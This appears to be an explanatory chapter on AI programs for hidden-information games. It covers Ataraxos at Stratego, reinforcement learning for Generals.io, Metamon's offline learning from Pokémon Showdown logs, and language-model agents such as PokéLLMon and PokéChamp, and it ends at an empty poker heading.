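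Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, which is a score of 85% if draws count as half a win. Strong Stratego players bluff and take risks, so even the best usually win by narrow margins, and no top player had ever won by a margin this large. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all the games.

At the World Championship in August 2025, any attendee could play the program, which won 38 games and lost two. These opponents were more varied than Niemeijer alone, but most would have played only briefly, so their games are weaker evidence of whether a determined opponent could find a flaw.

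Players who watched Ataraxos said it plays in ways they wouldn't. It moves pieces in ways that make their identities hard to guess, and it sometimes bluffs where people consider the risk far too high. It avoids battle and accepts a draw in the opening if continuing looks unfavourable, as it did in the 11th game against Niemeijer. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses the opponent's pieces, which some players consider rude.

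### Cost, and the match that never happened

Ataraxos learned from far fewer games than DeepNash, on far less hardware.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips for 2–3 months | 16 H100s for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
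| World Championship demonstrations | 19–9 (2023) | 38–2 (2025) |

DeepNash's training cost is approximate because it is based on one builder's memory of how long training took and which chips they used. The number of training games doesn't depend on hardware prices, and it shows that Ataraxos learned more from each game as well as running faster.

DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The best indirect evidence is their records against Niemeijer, who beat DeepNash in 2023 and won only one of his 20 games against Ataraxos. Games against older bots don't help compare the two, because both won at least 97% of their games against each of the same five bots, with similar scores, even though people found DeepNash much easier to beat.

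Much of the saving came from a Stratego simulator that runs on graphics processors and plays millions of moves a second. Showdown simulates Pokémon turns far more slowly, so records of human games are more attractive as training data. Problems outside games may have no simulator at all. Jacek Krywk wrote in Ars Technica, in a passage included in MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*, that negotiations, financial markets and military conflicts usually lack fixed rules and clear winners. The Ataraxos team replies that the gap between games and real problems is smaller than it looks, because work on any real problem begins with a simplified model of it.

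### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The same method worked in three other games with some adjustment. Barrage Stratego gives each player eight pieces instead of 40, which makes games shorter and more dependent on luck, so each match had 50 games. The belief network wasn't ready when the matches began, so the program played the first three matches without search. It beat Axel Hangg, ranked fourth in the world, 29–17 with four draws, and Sébastien Crot, ranked third, 36–12 with two draws. It also beat Niemeijer, who was ranked first in Barrage too, 26–21 with three draws. With search, it beat Niemeijer again, 31–14 with five draws, although he had already seen its setups in 50 games.

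Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team uses a limited supply of hints to play cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Ataraxos set records with two, three, four and five players. With three, it averaged 24.86 points and got a perfect score in 90% of games. The two-player version needed about a hundredth of the computing power of the previous record holder.

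In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, one player competes against two partners who can't see each other's hands. Over 10,000 deals, each played twice with the sides swapped, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by an average of 0.199 points, with a standard error of 0.015. The Hanabi and dou dizhu results don't include matches against people, so they show that the method works in different kinds of games but not how the programs compare with the best human players.

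### Generals.io with almost nothing added

Ataraxos still uses search, a belief network and a carefully scheduled penalty. The Generals.io program by Straka and colleagues drops search and the belief network and simplifies the penalty. In the one-against-one game, players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's hidden base, called the general. Both players move at once, every half second. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops, so a player can infer whether the opponent is expanding or building up an army.

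The network played only its current self and learned without human games. Its only rewards were for winning or losing, apart from a small bonus for keeping its play varied. Untrained players almost never find the enemy general by accident, so training began with the two generals two to six squares apart and gradually moved them to the normal distance. Like Ataraxos, the program learned from only the quarter of moves that mattered most. It also played with an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training. From round 4,000 on, this averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by 65 Elo points on average. Averaging parameters takes less computation than averaging past policies, but it doesn't produce the same choices.

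Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program then ran on a laptop for two months on the public ladder, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82% of its 1,069 games against people. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, even though Mithraaaa could study the program over those games and it did not change. It also beat shimatetsu, who shared the highest human rating of the period, 32–18. People must make every decision in half a second, so the program may owe part of its lead to speed.

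Earlier learning programs for Generals.io had relied on human replays, extra rewards and a small population of opponents. Straka and colleagues found that extra rewards helped mostly early in training. In tests on one processor, runs with extra rewards led those without by 150 Elo points after 24 hours but by only 90 after 48, and the researchers suspect that longer training would narrow the gap further. They also tried three schedules for reducing the size of updates and the bonus for varied play, and all three produced programs of similar strength. This suggests that the exact schedule matters less than Sokota and colleagues thought, but the researchers ran each schedule only once.

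### Noise in judging a move

All of these methods depend on estimating a move's advantage, and in games with hidden information, the standard way of doing this is unusually noisy. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) looks at how the expected result changes after the move and after each later one. With *V*(*s*ₜ) for the value of the position at step *t* and *r*ₜ for any reward, the change at each step is

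δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ),

and the estimated advantage is δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …. The discount γ is usually 1 or close to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later changes count.

In chess, a strong player's later moves are nearly always the best available, so the later changes in estimated value are close to zero, but this isn't true when good play requires randomness. If we treat the defender in the stay-or-switch turn as moving second without seeing the attacker's choice, both attacks are worth 0.55 at equilibrium, so the true advantage of striking is zero. But when the defender stays, striking is worth 0.8, and GAE with λ = 1 estimates its advantage as +0.25. When the defender switches, striking is worth 0.4 and the estimate is −0.15. The estimates average out to zero, but the estimate from any single game is wrong. Fan and Farina, who also worked on Ataraxos,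 show that this noise remains even if the value network is perfect.

Their replacement, Q-boosting, uses a network that estimates the value of every action and receives the hidden information as input during training. The estimator averages over the defender's whole mix of actions instead of using only the one the defender chose, which gives 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.55. Subtracting the position's value gives an advantage of exactly zero. The network's estimates are never perfect, so Q-boosting replaces noise from random moves with errors in the network, and it helps as long as those errors are small enough.

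In mid-sized games where Fan and Farina could measure exploitability exactly, a version of PPO with this estimator was at least 15% less exploitable than tuned alternatives. It also beat PerfectDou at dou dizhu after a comparable amount of training.

GAE's noise makes learning less efficient, but the Generals.io program still reached superhuman play using GAE throughout. Ataraxos used the same kind of estimate for its moves but set λ to 0.5, so each later change counted half as much as the one before. For Barrage Stratego, its builders set λ to zero, which ignores later changes and relies entirely on the value network.

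## Learning from records of human games

A program that learns only from self-play starts by making random moves, which rarely lead to sensible tactics for thousands of different teams. Grigsby and colleagues therefore started from records of human games. Showdown has hosted competitive Pokémon for over a decade, and players save logs of their battles to study, share or document tournament results. Metamon, the team's project at the University of Texas at Austin, turns these logs into training data for a network that chooses moves without searching.

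Each record shows a player acting on a partial view of the opponent's team, and how the battle turned out. To predict what a good player will do, a network has to learn some of that player's reasoning about the opponent. Nobody has to write down which species or moves go together. The network's input also includes everything that has happened in the battle so far, so its choices can depend on how the current opponent has played.

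### Rebuilding what each player saw

The logs omit much of what the players knew. They show the battle as a spectator saw it, so moves and items that never affected play are missing. Metamon's software fills the gaps in four steps:

1. It replays the battle from the log and notes what each creature reveals.
2. At the end, it guesses whatever is still unknown, using Showdown's statistics on what players usually choose.
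3. It returns to the first turn and gives one player their completed team, while keeping the other team as hidden as it was on each turn.
4. It converts the result to the format in which a program receives a live battle.

Repeating this for the other player gives two records per battle. The first dataset covered battles from 2014 to September 2024 in the four oldest generations and held about 950,000 records with 38 million decisions.

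The software often has to guess many of the missing details. In a 2018 battle that Grigsby and colleagues give as an example, one player's six creatures revealed only seven of their 24 moves. A Jynx revealed nothing except its species, so the software supplied its item, ability and all four moves. A Piloswine used only Earthquake, and the software added Avalanche, Stealth Rock and Stone Edge. If the real Piloswine didn't know Avalanche, the reconstructed record shows its owner passing up a move that wasn't available, and a network trained on that record may learn to avoid Avalanche too.

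The log may not show a player's choice when it has no effect on the battle, for example because the creature is asleep. Metamon fills in these choices with the predictions of a small network that imitates people, and discards battles that it can't reconstruct with confidence. The records also contain no illegal moves, because Showdown doesn't offer them to players. In live battles against people, the trained programs chose an illegal action on 2–5% of turns, usually when they were already losing, and the software substituted a random legal one.

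Later versions of the Metamon dataset fill in missing details with guesses based on teams revealed in other battles. The published version of the paper by Grigsby and colleagues reports 3.5 million records after adding ninth-generation battles. The total has since passed 5 million, according to the project's documentation, UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*.

### Memory in place of a belief

On each turn, the network receives 87 words and 48 numbers that describe the player's own team, the opponent's creature on the field, and conditions such as the weather. One Transformer condenses this into a summary of the turn. A second Transformer reads the summaries of all the turns so far, and the network uses its output to assign probabilities to nine actions and estimate how well each will turn out. Grigsby and colleagues trained versions with 15, 50 and 200 million parameters on a single machine with eight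 graphics processors.

Unlike Foul Play and PokaiTrainer, Metamon's network has no explicit list of what the opponent might have. In the original design, it doesn't receive a record of the opposing creatures that have already appeared, so it has to retain them in memory from earlier turns. Grigsby and colleagues reason that training the network to win will lead it to form a better estimate of the opponent, because better estimates win more battles.

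The evidence that it does so is indirect. Showdown has a rule called Sleep Clause, under which an attempt to put a second opposing creature to sleep fails and wastes the turn. The programs follow the rule well, which requires remembering that they put a creature to sleep and that it hasn't woken up. This shows that the network remembers what it has seen, which is easier than inferring what it hasn't. Straka and colleagues looked inside their network for a guess about the hidden base in Generals.io, but Grigsby and colleagues did not do the same for hidden creatures.

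The programs' failures suggest that the network's estimate depends heavily on what was in its training data. In long battles, the programs sometimes began to make nonsensical moves, particularly against rare teams or unusual strategies. They also kept poor track of power points, which limit how often a creature can use each move. The developers left these counts out of the input because they are unreliable in the logs. The strongest programs' most noticeable weakness was losing to opponents who made them run out of power points.

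Later Metamon models depend less on memory because their input includes more information about the opponent. In ninth-generation games it includes the opponent's team preview, and one version adds the moves that the opponent's active creature has already revealed.

### Why not simply copy people?

Imitation learning trains the network to give high probability to whatever the recorded player did. The records include players of every level, so a pure imitator learns their mistakes along with their good moves. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same records but gives more weight to decisions that seem to have been good.

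To judge the decisions, Metamon trains a critic alongside the policy. For a battle history *h* and an action *a*, the critic estimates *Q*(*h*, *a*), the total reward still to come. Rewards are +100 for a win and −100 for a loss, plus much smaller amounts for knocking out creatures, gaining an advantage in hit points and causing conditions such as paralysis. After each recorded decision, the critic moves its estimate towards

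*r*ₜ + γ Σ_b π(*b* | *h*ₜ₊₁) *Q*(*h*ₜ₊₁, *b*),

the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next turn under the network's own policy π. With γ at 0.999, a win 50 turns away keeps about 95% of its value. Using the network's policy for the next turn also means that a good move doesn't get the blame when the recorded player blunders later.

The policy then learns by minimizing the following quantity, averaged over the recorded decisions:

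−*w*(*h*, *a*) log π(*a* | *h*) − λ Σ_b π(*b* | *h*) *Q*(*h*, *b*).

The first part is imitation, with each decision given a weight *w* that depends on the action's advantage, *A*(*h*, *a*) = *Q*(*h*, *a*) − Σ_b π(*b* | *h*) *Q*(*h*, *b*). The second part pushes the policy towards any action to which the critic assigns a high value, whether or not a person took it.

| Version | Weight *w* | λ |
|---|---|---|
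| Imitation | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(β*A*), within fixed limits | 0 |
| Binary | 1 if *A* is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Binary plus maximization | 1 if *A* is positive, otherwise 0 | above 0 |

Suppose that in some position 70% of recorded players attacked and 30% switched, and the critic estimates that attacking wins 40% of the time and switching 60%. An imitator copies the 70–30 split and wins 46% of the time. Relative to that average, attacking has an advantage of −0.06 and switching +0.14. The binary version discards the attacks and learns to switch every time, which wins 60% of the time. The exponential version, with β = 5 and advantages measured in win probability, learns to switch about 54% of the time.

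With λ at zero, all three versions learn only from actions that people took. This matters because the critic's estimates are unreliable for actions that are rare or absent in the data. If the critic wrongly gives such a move a 90% chance of winning, a program that plays new games will try it, lose and correct the estimate. A program that learns only from recorded games can't do this, so a large λ can make it prefer moves that the critic overrates for lack of evidence.

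The objective also rewards beating the kinds of opponents in the data, which is not the same as playing an equilibrium strategy. If recorded defenders stayed half the time in the stay-or-switch turn, the binary version would learn to strike every time, which a defender can exploit.

In tests, offline reinforcement learning beat imitation at every network size, while the different weights produced similar results. A larger network helped imitation more clearly than it helped reinforcement learning. Errors in the data caused some of the gap between the two methods. When Grigsby and colleagues filled in the missing decisions with a more accurate predictor, the 15-million-parameter imitator overtook the 200-million-parameter one, though it still trailed the reinforcement learners. This change made no difference to the reinforcement learners, which suggests they had already learned to ignore the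 bad entries.

### Self-play with deliberately strange teams

Grigsby and colleagues next had their programs play one another on a private copy of the ladder, added the battles to the human records, and trained again. These battles need no reconstruction, because the software records exactly what information each program had. But they can introduce a different error. If the programs use ordinary teams but play unlike people, the network may learn to predict that human opponents with ordinary teams will play like programs.

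The researchers avoided this by making the self-play battles look unusual. They generated 1,000 intentionally varied teams for each format, so the network could learn how moves and chance events work without confusing self-play opponents with real ones. For example, if self-play teams open with a rare creature, a standard opening in a real battle does not suggest that the opponent is a program.

A direct test supported this caution. SyntheticRL-V1 had trained on about one million human records and two million from battles with unusual teams. One copy continued training with two million more records, from self-play with realistic teams. In 500 battles per generation, it beat the original 59–64% of the time, while a copy trained for just as long on the old data won 48–54%. Against people, though, the self-play copy improved only inconsistently. After watching its battles, Grigsby and colleagues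 concluded that it was playing as if every opponent were SyntheticRL-V1. This is some evidence that the network adapts its play to the opponent it predicts.

They went back to unusual teams and a wider mix of opponents. They trained their final model, SyntheticRL-V2, from scratch on five million records, about a fifth of which were human. Training used the binary weight and a critic that estimates value by choosing among 96 ranges of reward. This design made the critic more accurate, and training then rejected many more of the recorded decisions. That suited a dataset where most decisions were at beginner or intermediate level.

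UT-Austin-RPL later compared its models by having them play one another in the same formats with the same set of expert-made teams. The percentages are GXE calculated within this group of programs, so they don't correspond to ratings against people.

| Model | Training records | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small imitator, corrected data | 1 million human | 24% | 36% | 39% | 35% |
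| Large offline learner | 1 million human | 25% | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| SyntheticRL-V1 | 1 million human, 2 million self-play | 43% | 39% | 42% | 46% |
| SyntheticRL-V2 | 1 million human, 4 million self-play | 50% | 59% | 55% | 55% |
| Kakuna (December 2025) | 4 million human, 18 million self-play | 75% | 66% | 63% | 60% |

Careful imitation and offline reinforcement learning performed similarly when trained on the same human records, even though the offline model was more than ten times as large. The models trained on self-play did much better. Because the models also differ in size and training details, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

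### Against bots and people

The learned programs were first tested against simple rule-based programs, such as one that always uses the most damaging attack, and soon beat them so reliably that the tests stopped being informative. Against people, such rule-based programs do especially badly in the older games. The best-known one won 28 and lost 32 ninth-generation random battles on the public ladder, but won only 16 and lost 59 in first-generation OU.

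Foul Play was a harder opponent. In matches of 300 battles per generation, Grigsby and colleagues' best model drew with it in the third and fourth generations and beat it in the first and second, where battles are longest. Foul Play had only recently added support for these old games, so the results may understate how well its method can play them.

The team also entered its models on Showdown's ranked ladder between December 2024 and March 2025, each under its own username. The large offline learner, trained only on human records, reached a GXE of 41–58%, depending on the generation. SyntheticRL-V2 reached 64–80%. It won 367 battles, lost 236 and peaked at 31st in first-generation OU. Its GXE there settled at 79.9% but then fell because a tournament required strong players to start new accounts with low ratings.

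Showdown publishes ratings only for each format's top 500, so SyntheticRL-V2's reported rank in the top 10% of active players is an estimate. Grigsby and colleagues recovered other ratings from the logs of battles played in February and March 2025, which involved 14,022 usernames. Of these, 5,095 had played first-generation OU, and 2,661 had played it enough to have a usable rating. Many players have several accounts, so the 10% figure is more accurate for usernames than for people.

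The programs chose reasonable openings, switched safely and anticipated opponents' moves. They also played so quickly that the developers added random delays to hide their speed. As a side effect of the small rewards, the programs kept healing their creatures in hopeless positions to put off losing.

### Newer models and the human ladder

The 2025 PokéAgent Challenge prompted Metamon's developers to add ninth-generation OU. It was initially unclear whether a network without search could handle its much larger range of teams. Karten et al. and UT-Austin-RPL report these GXE ratings against people.

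| Model | Parameters | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2 | 200 million | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
| Abra (July 2025) | 57 million | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Kadabra3 (September 2025) | 57 million | 80% | – | – | – | 64% |
| Kakuna (December 2025) | 142 million | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |
| TaurosV0 (May 2026) | 62 million | 83% | – | – | – | – |

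Abra and Kadabra3 are the same size, but Kadabra3 trained on far more self-play. Kakuna is an earlier model trained further on seven million new self-play records. In those games, the programs chose lower-rated moves more often than usual, which gave the critic more evidence about moves that strong play normally avoids. Kakuna's training also gave less weight to human records and prioritized self-play from higher-rated programs.

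The gains are uneven across generations. In the second, third and fourth, Kakuna did much better than SyntheticRL-V2 against other programs, but its ratings against people were barely different. The developers had focused less on those formats during the competition. Third-generation ratings also have less room to improve, because the best players' GXE there is only a little higher than the typical player's. Still, the contrast shows that beating earlier versions of a program is an unreliable guide to beating people.

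In first-generation OU, combinations of several Metamon models have reached first place on the human ladder. Some of the models propose moves, others judge them, and a handwritten rule picks one based on the models' ratings, their uncertainty and how much they disagree. These combinations play better than a single network.

### Reducing the share of human games

A program that learns from human games might be limited by the players' habits. It could copy openings that are popular but weak, and its critic has no good evidence about moves that people rarely try.

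Xianwei Shi and three colleagues gradually replaced the human data used to train PA-Agent because weak human decisions were interfering with learning. They describe their method in the paper by Karten and colleagues. They began with Metamon's human records and the same kind of input, and changed the network to give more weight to recent events in the battle. Over six rounds, their models played one another and trained on the results, while the human share of the data fell from 100% to 10%. PA-Agent won the first-generation tournament at the PokéAgent Challenge, with a GXE of 80.35% against the other programs in the qualifying stage. Its builders don't report a comparison with a fixed share of human data, and they also chose their teams carefully, so it is unclear how much reducing the human share contributed.

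The runner-up, 4thLesson, also moved away from human games. It started with SyntheticRL-V2 and trained it further on 1.3 to 1.4 million battles between programs. Team Q, the ninth-generation finalist, first trained its network against simple rule-based bots to teach it the mechanics, and then against a fixed strong opponent and earlier versions of itself.

UT-Austin-RPL attributes almost all of Metamon's improvement to large, varied collections of battles between programs, and now recommends using human records as a starting point for training. Its results support that advice. The large offline learner, trained on the same million human records as SyntheticRL-V2's predecessors, reached only the level of an intermediate player. Adding self-play produced programs that outperform most of the people whose games they were first trained on.

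Human games can still influence a program's play after it surpasses the average player. PA-Agent and Kakuna both still used them to some extent, and self-play that starts from human-like policies may never explore strategies that people have overlooked. In March 2026, Karten and colleagues judged their strongest models competitive with top human players but not superhuman. Training a comparable program without any human games would show how much of the gap to superhuman play comes from the human starting point.

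## Language-model agents

Metamon's networks needed millions of recorded battles to learn which creatures beat which. A general-purpose language model's training text already covers much of this, including type charts, damage formulas and years of forum arguments about teams. Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, argue that this knowledge can narrow a search to the strategies people use, without any training on Pokémon battles. On this view, the builder only needs a good harness, the software that describes the battle to the model and carries out its moves. The model might also judge positions better than a handwritten formula such as Foul Play's.

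### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta's researchers published in 2022, was the best-known early program to combine a language model with planning. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, write down their orders and reveal them all at once. Players can see the whole board, but not one another's orders before the reveal or conversations they aren't part of.

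Cicero's planning component predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far, then chose orders for Cicero that would do well against those predictions while staying close to how people play. The language model, which Meta had trained further on messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

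Both parts of Cicero learned from records of Diplomacy games, so its result doesn't show that a general model is enough. Its planner chose the moves, and its language model handled the negotiation. Pokémon battles involve no negotiation, so agents built for them use the language model to choose moves.

### PokéLLMon and the battle as text

In *POKÉLLMON*, Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) let a language model choose every action in eighth-generation random battles. Each turn, their software converts Showdown's messages into a text description of the player's team, what the opponent has revealed, conditions such as the weather, and recent turns. The model replies with a move or a switch.

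The language models first played without further help against a rule-based bot that human ladder players had beaten in 60% of 254 battles. GPT-4 won 26% of 100 battles, GPT-3.5 won 4% of 100, and LLaMA-2 won 8% of 200. A program that always used its most powerful move won 10%.

Hu and colleagues then tested the models on the type chart, a basic part of Pokémon knowledge, by asking about all 324 pairings of an attacking type with a defending type. By their table, GPT-4 got 262 right, or 81%, although the text of the paper gives 84%. LLaMA-2 got 184, fewer than the 204 it would have got by answering "standard damage" every time, and GPT-3.5 got only 64. GPT-4 got most of the chart right but still often chose ineffective moves, because a battle requires comparing the types of many creatures and moves at once.

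The builders added three kinds of help, one after another.

| Version of the agent | Wins in 100 battles against the bot |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the description only | 26 |
| With feedback from earlier turns | 36 |
| With retrieved game knowledge as well | 58 |
| With a vote among three answers as well | 64 |

The feedback covers the results of the last few actions, including the damage they caused, whether they worked, and who moved first. Without it, the agent kept using a Water attack on a Toxicroak whose Dry Skin ability makes it immune. The opponent used the free turns to triple Toxicroak's attack and won.

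The retrieved knowledge comes from a Pokémon encyclopaedia, which lists type advantages and describes the effects of moves and abilities. Adding only the type advantages raised the win count from 36 to 55, while adding only the effect descriptions raised it to 40. With the descriptions, the agent began to use specialised moves at sensible times, such as when it made a Klefki levitate to protect it from Ground attacks. GPT-4 could already answer most questions about types, so the larger gain from type information suggests that much of the difficulty lay in applying the knowledge during a battle.

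The vote is meant to reduce what Hu and colleagues call panic switching. When they asked the model to reason in writing before it acted, it won 54 battles instead of 58. Facing a powerful creature, it would describe the danger at length and switch to another of its own, then do the same on the next turn, which gave the opponent free turns. It switched on 26% of turns, up from 17%, and 11% of its switches came straight after another switch. Asking for three separate answers and playing the most common one cut the share of back-to-back switches to 2%.

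Voting suppresses choices that the model makes only occasionally. If the model would switch in 20% of its answers to a position, a majority vote of three answers leads to a switch only about 10% of the time. In positions that call for randomness, voting also makes play a little more predictable, since a 60–40 mix becomes about 65–35. With 100 battles per version, chance could easily explain the rise from 58 wins to 64, but the rise from 26 to 58 is far too large to be due to chance.

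In January 2024, PokéLLMon won 48.6% of 105 ladder battles against people. It also won 56% of 50 battles against an invited player with over 15 years' experience of Pokémon games. Hu and colleagues chose this player to represent average human ability, and they describe the results as human parity. The margin of error is about ten percentage points for the first figure and 14 for the second, and neither result shows how PokéLLMon would do against strong players.

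PokéLLMon mostly chose moves for immediate gain. It won only three of 16 ladder battles against opponents who used attrition, repeatedly healing a creature with high defence, compared with 48 of the other 89. Breaking such a defence takes several turns of strengthening an attacker first, and PokéLLMon kept no plan from one turn to the next.

Experienced opponents also fooled PokéLLMon with switches. One sent out a Kyurem, which is weak to Dragon attacks, when the agent had a single enhanced attack available. The agent chose a Dragon move, and the opponent switched to a creature immune to it. An attacker who always strikes the creature on the field makes the same mistake in the stay-or-switch turn.

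### PokéChamp adds a short search

PokéChamp, by Karten, Nguyen and Jin, plays ninth-generation OU and uses the language model at three points in a search. Each turn, it does the following:

1. **Fill in hidden details.** Showdown's usage statistics supply likely moves, items and statistics for the opponent's creatures. The language model also estimates attack and defence from the battle so far.
2. **Propose moves.** The model names a few actions worth considering. The software adds the best attack by its own calculation and the switch that Abyssal, a rule-based bot, would make.
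3. **Predict replies.** The model names the opponent's most likely actions.
4. **Simulate.** A local copy of Showdown's simulator calculates where each combination leads, using average results for chance events.
5. **Score the positions.** After a small fixed number of turns, the model gives each position a score. Effective moves and surviving creatures raise it, while a speed disadvantage or too much switching lowers it.
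6. **Choose.** The program takes the worst score for each of its own options and plays the option whose worst score is highest.

The model doesn't have to do arithmetic. Before multipliers such as type advantage, an attack does

(2/5 × level + 2) × power × *A*/*D* ÷ 50 + 2

damage, where *A* is the attacker's relevant attack statistic and *D* the defender's relevant defence. At level 100, an attack with power 90 does about 78 damage if *A* and *D* are equal, and about 93 if *A* is a fifth higher. The software uses this formula to work out how many turns each move needs for a knockout and includes the results in the model's instructions. For one matchup, it listed five turns as the fastest way for a Dragapult to knock out a Primarina, which could knock out the Dragapult in two.

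The final step assumes that the opponent can respond to the program's choice, as expectiminimax does, so PokéChamp also strikes every time in the stay-or-switch turn. Karten, Nguyen and Jin chose not to randomize between actions, to save computation. The search considers only the replies that the model lists, so if the list leaves out the switch, the search values striking at 0.8 instead of 0.4. On recorded human games, the model's first guess at the opponent's action was right 13–16% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. Its first five guesses included the actual action in 39–53% of cases, depending on the players' rating. Several actions may be equally good, so a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a bad move, but the search often plans against replies that the opponent won't make.

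These are the win rates against Abyssal. Terastallization and Dynamax are transformations that a player can use once per battle. Terastallization changes a creature's type, and Dynamax makes it temporarily stronger.

| | OU, ninth generation | OU, same teams, no Terastallization | Random battles, eighth generation, no Dynamax | Random battles, eighth generation, with Dynamax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
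| PokéChamp with GPT-4o | 84% | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| PokéChamp with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 56% | 83% | 64% | 52% |
| PokéLLMon with GPT-4o | 40% | 60% | 56% | 36% |
| Damage calculation alone | 44% | 56% | 44% | 16% |

PokéChamp also beat PokéLLMon in 76% of games when both used GPT-4o. With the much smaller Llama model, PokéChamp still won 64% of games against PokéLLMon with GPT-4o. The harness therefore mattered at least as much as the model. The model also contributed, since the damage calculation alone did worse in every format. Some of these rates may come from only 25 games, which gives a standard error of up to ten percentage points, so the smaller gaps are unreliable.

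### How PokéChamp got its ladder rating

PokéChamp played 50 games on the ninth-generation OU ladder in September 2024 and reached an Elo just above 1300. It lost about a third of them by running out of time, since Showdown gave each player 150 seconds plus up to 15 more per turn, and won 76% of the rest. Karten, Nguyen and Jin excluded the time losses and projected a rating of 1300–1500, which would place it between the top 30% and the top 10% of players.

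This choice makes a large difference. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 76% of games is about 200 points stronger than the average opponent. With time losses counted, PokéChamp won about 51% of its games, which makes it roughly equal to its opponents. The projection also assumes that it would have won as often in the games it didn't finish. That may be too generous, because long games use more time, and PokéChamp struggled against the defensive teams that tend to prolong them.

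A faster version, tested in March 2025, let the model choose each turn between searching and using the best move from the damage calculation. Its rating fluctuated between 1150 and 1310. Karten, Nguyen and Jin attribute this to changes in popular teams and strategies, suggesting that the model relied on what it had learned in training even when the harness supplied current statistics. If so, built-in knowledge can hurt play as the game changes. But the faster version also searched less, so the test can't show whether outdated knowledge or reduced search was responsible.

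PokéChamp's main weakness was against opponents who kept switching creatures. In one battle, it repeated a Fighting move while the opponent alternated between two creatures that resist that move. People who knew they were playing PokéChamp at live demonstrations found and exploited this weakness. The researchers concluded that tests should keep the program anonymous, but anonymous tests don't show how easily an informed opponent can beat it.

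### The PokéAgent baselines of March 2026

For the PokéAgent Challenge, Karten and colleagues turned PokéChamp into a general harness and ran newer models in ninth-generation OU. Without the harness, Gemini 3 Flash had a GXE of 71% and the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had 29%. The harness raised Gemma's GXE to 53%. These ratings come from games among language-model agents, so Gemini's 71% is not comparable to the 71% that Metamon's Kakuna reached against people.

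On the competition's own ladder, where programs of all kinds played each other, the top entries all used reinforcement learning or search. Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that these specialist programs far outperform language models in battles. They attributed the gap to language models' inability to do some calculations reliably from instructions alone, such as estimating probabilities and modelling the opponent.

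Time limits exaggerated the gap. The usual limit of 60–90 seconds a turn was too short for many models, and their agents either switched to simpler methods when time ran low or lost on time. The organisers have since opened a separate ladder with almost unlimited time. This table lists some of the ladder's 14 models, ranked by GXE. The number of games is each model's total cost divided by its cost per game.

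| Model | Rank | Output per turn (tokens) | Cost per game | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 54 | $0.07 | about 134 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4,270 | $1.25 | about 130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 76 | $0.02 | about 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 137 | $0.34 | about 216 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 6,218 | $0.12 | about 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 4,510 | $0.21 | about 18 |

Models that wrote more per turn didn't reliably rank higher, and the top model wrote almost nothing. Some models played only 11 or 18 games, so their ranks are very uncertain.

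Karten and colleagues also saw a version of panic in battles, in which weaker models followed a small mistake with more mistakes and lost games they could still have won. Qwen models got stuck repeating their analysis. In one battle, Qwen 3 used up its decision time recalculating damage and rechecking simple type matchups, while its opponent, Gemma 3, briefly described a plan and acted on it. Claude models followed false information in their notes for long periods, Gemini models went back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to poor plans. Some of these descriptions come at least partly from the competition's other track, in which agents played through a Pokémon role-playing game. GPT's bad plans, for example, lasted for hours or days, far longer than any battle.

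The winning team in the role-playing track had a language model break the game into steps and write a simple program for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent reached the first major milestone in about 40 minutes, compared with 89 minutes for the best agent that relied on a language model throughout. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works in competitive battles.

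### Do ordinary benchmarks predict battling skill?

Language models that score well on one standard test usually score well on others. In BenchPress, a collection of results for 83 models on 49 benchmarks, two underlying factors explain more than 90% of the variation. When Karten and colleagues added Pokémon ratings for the 16 models that appear in both datasets, the same two factors explained only 27% of the variation in those ratings.

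Karten and colleagues also directly compared the Pokémon rankings with those from the 49 benchmarks. Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. The researchers call battling nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, to what existing tests measure.

That conclusion is too strong. A correlation of 0.77 is substantial, although as the highest of 49 values from only 16 models, it will partly reflect luck. Ratings based on a few games are also noisy, which lowers every correlation. The results support the weaker claim that a high score on coding or mathematics tests is a poor guide to how well a model will battle.

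### Poker results from 2026

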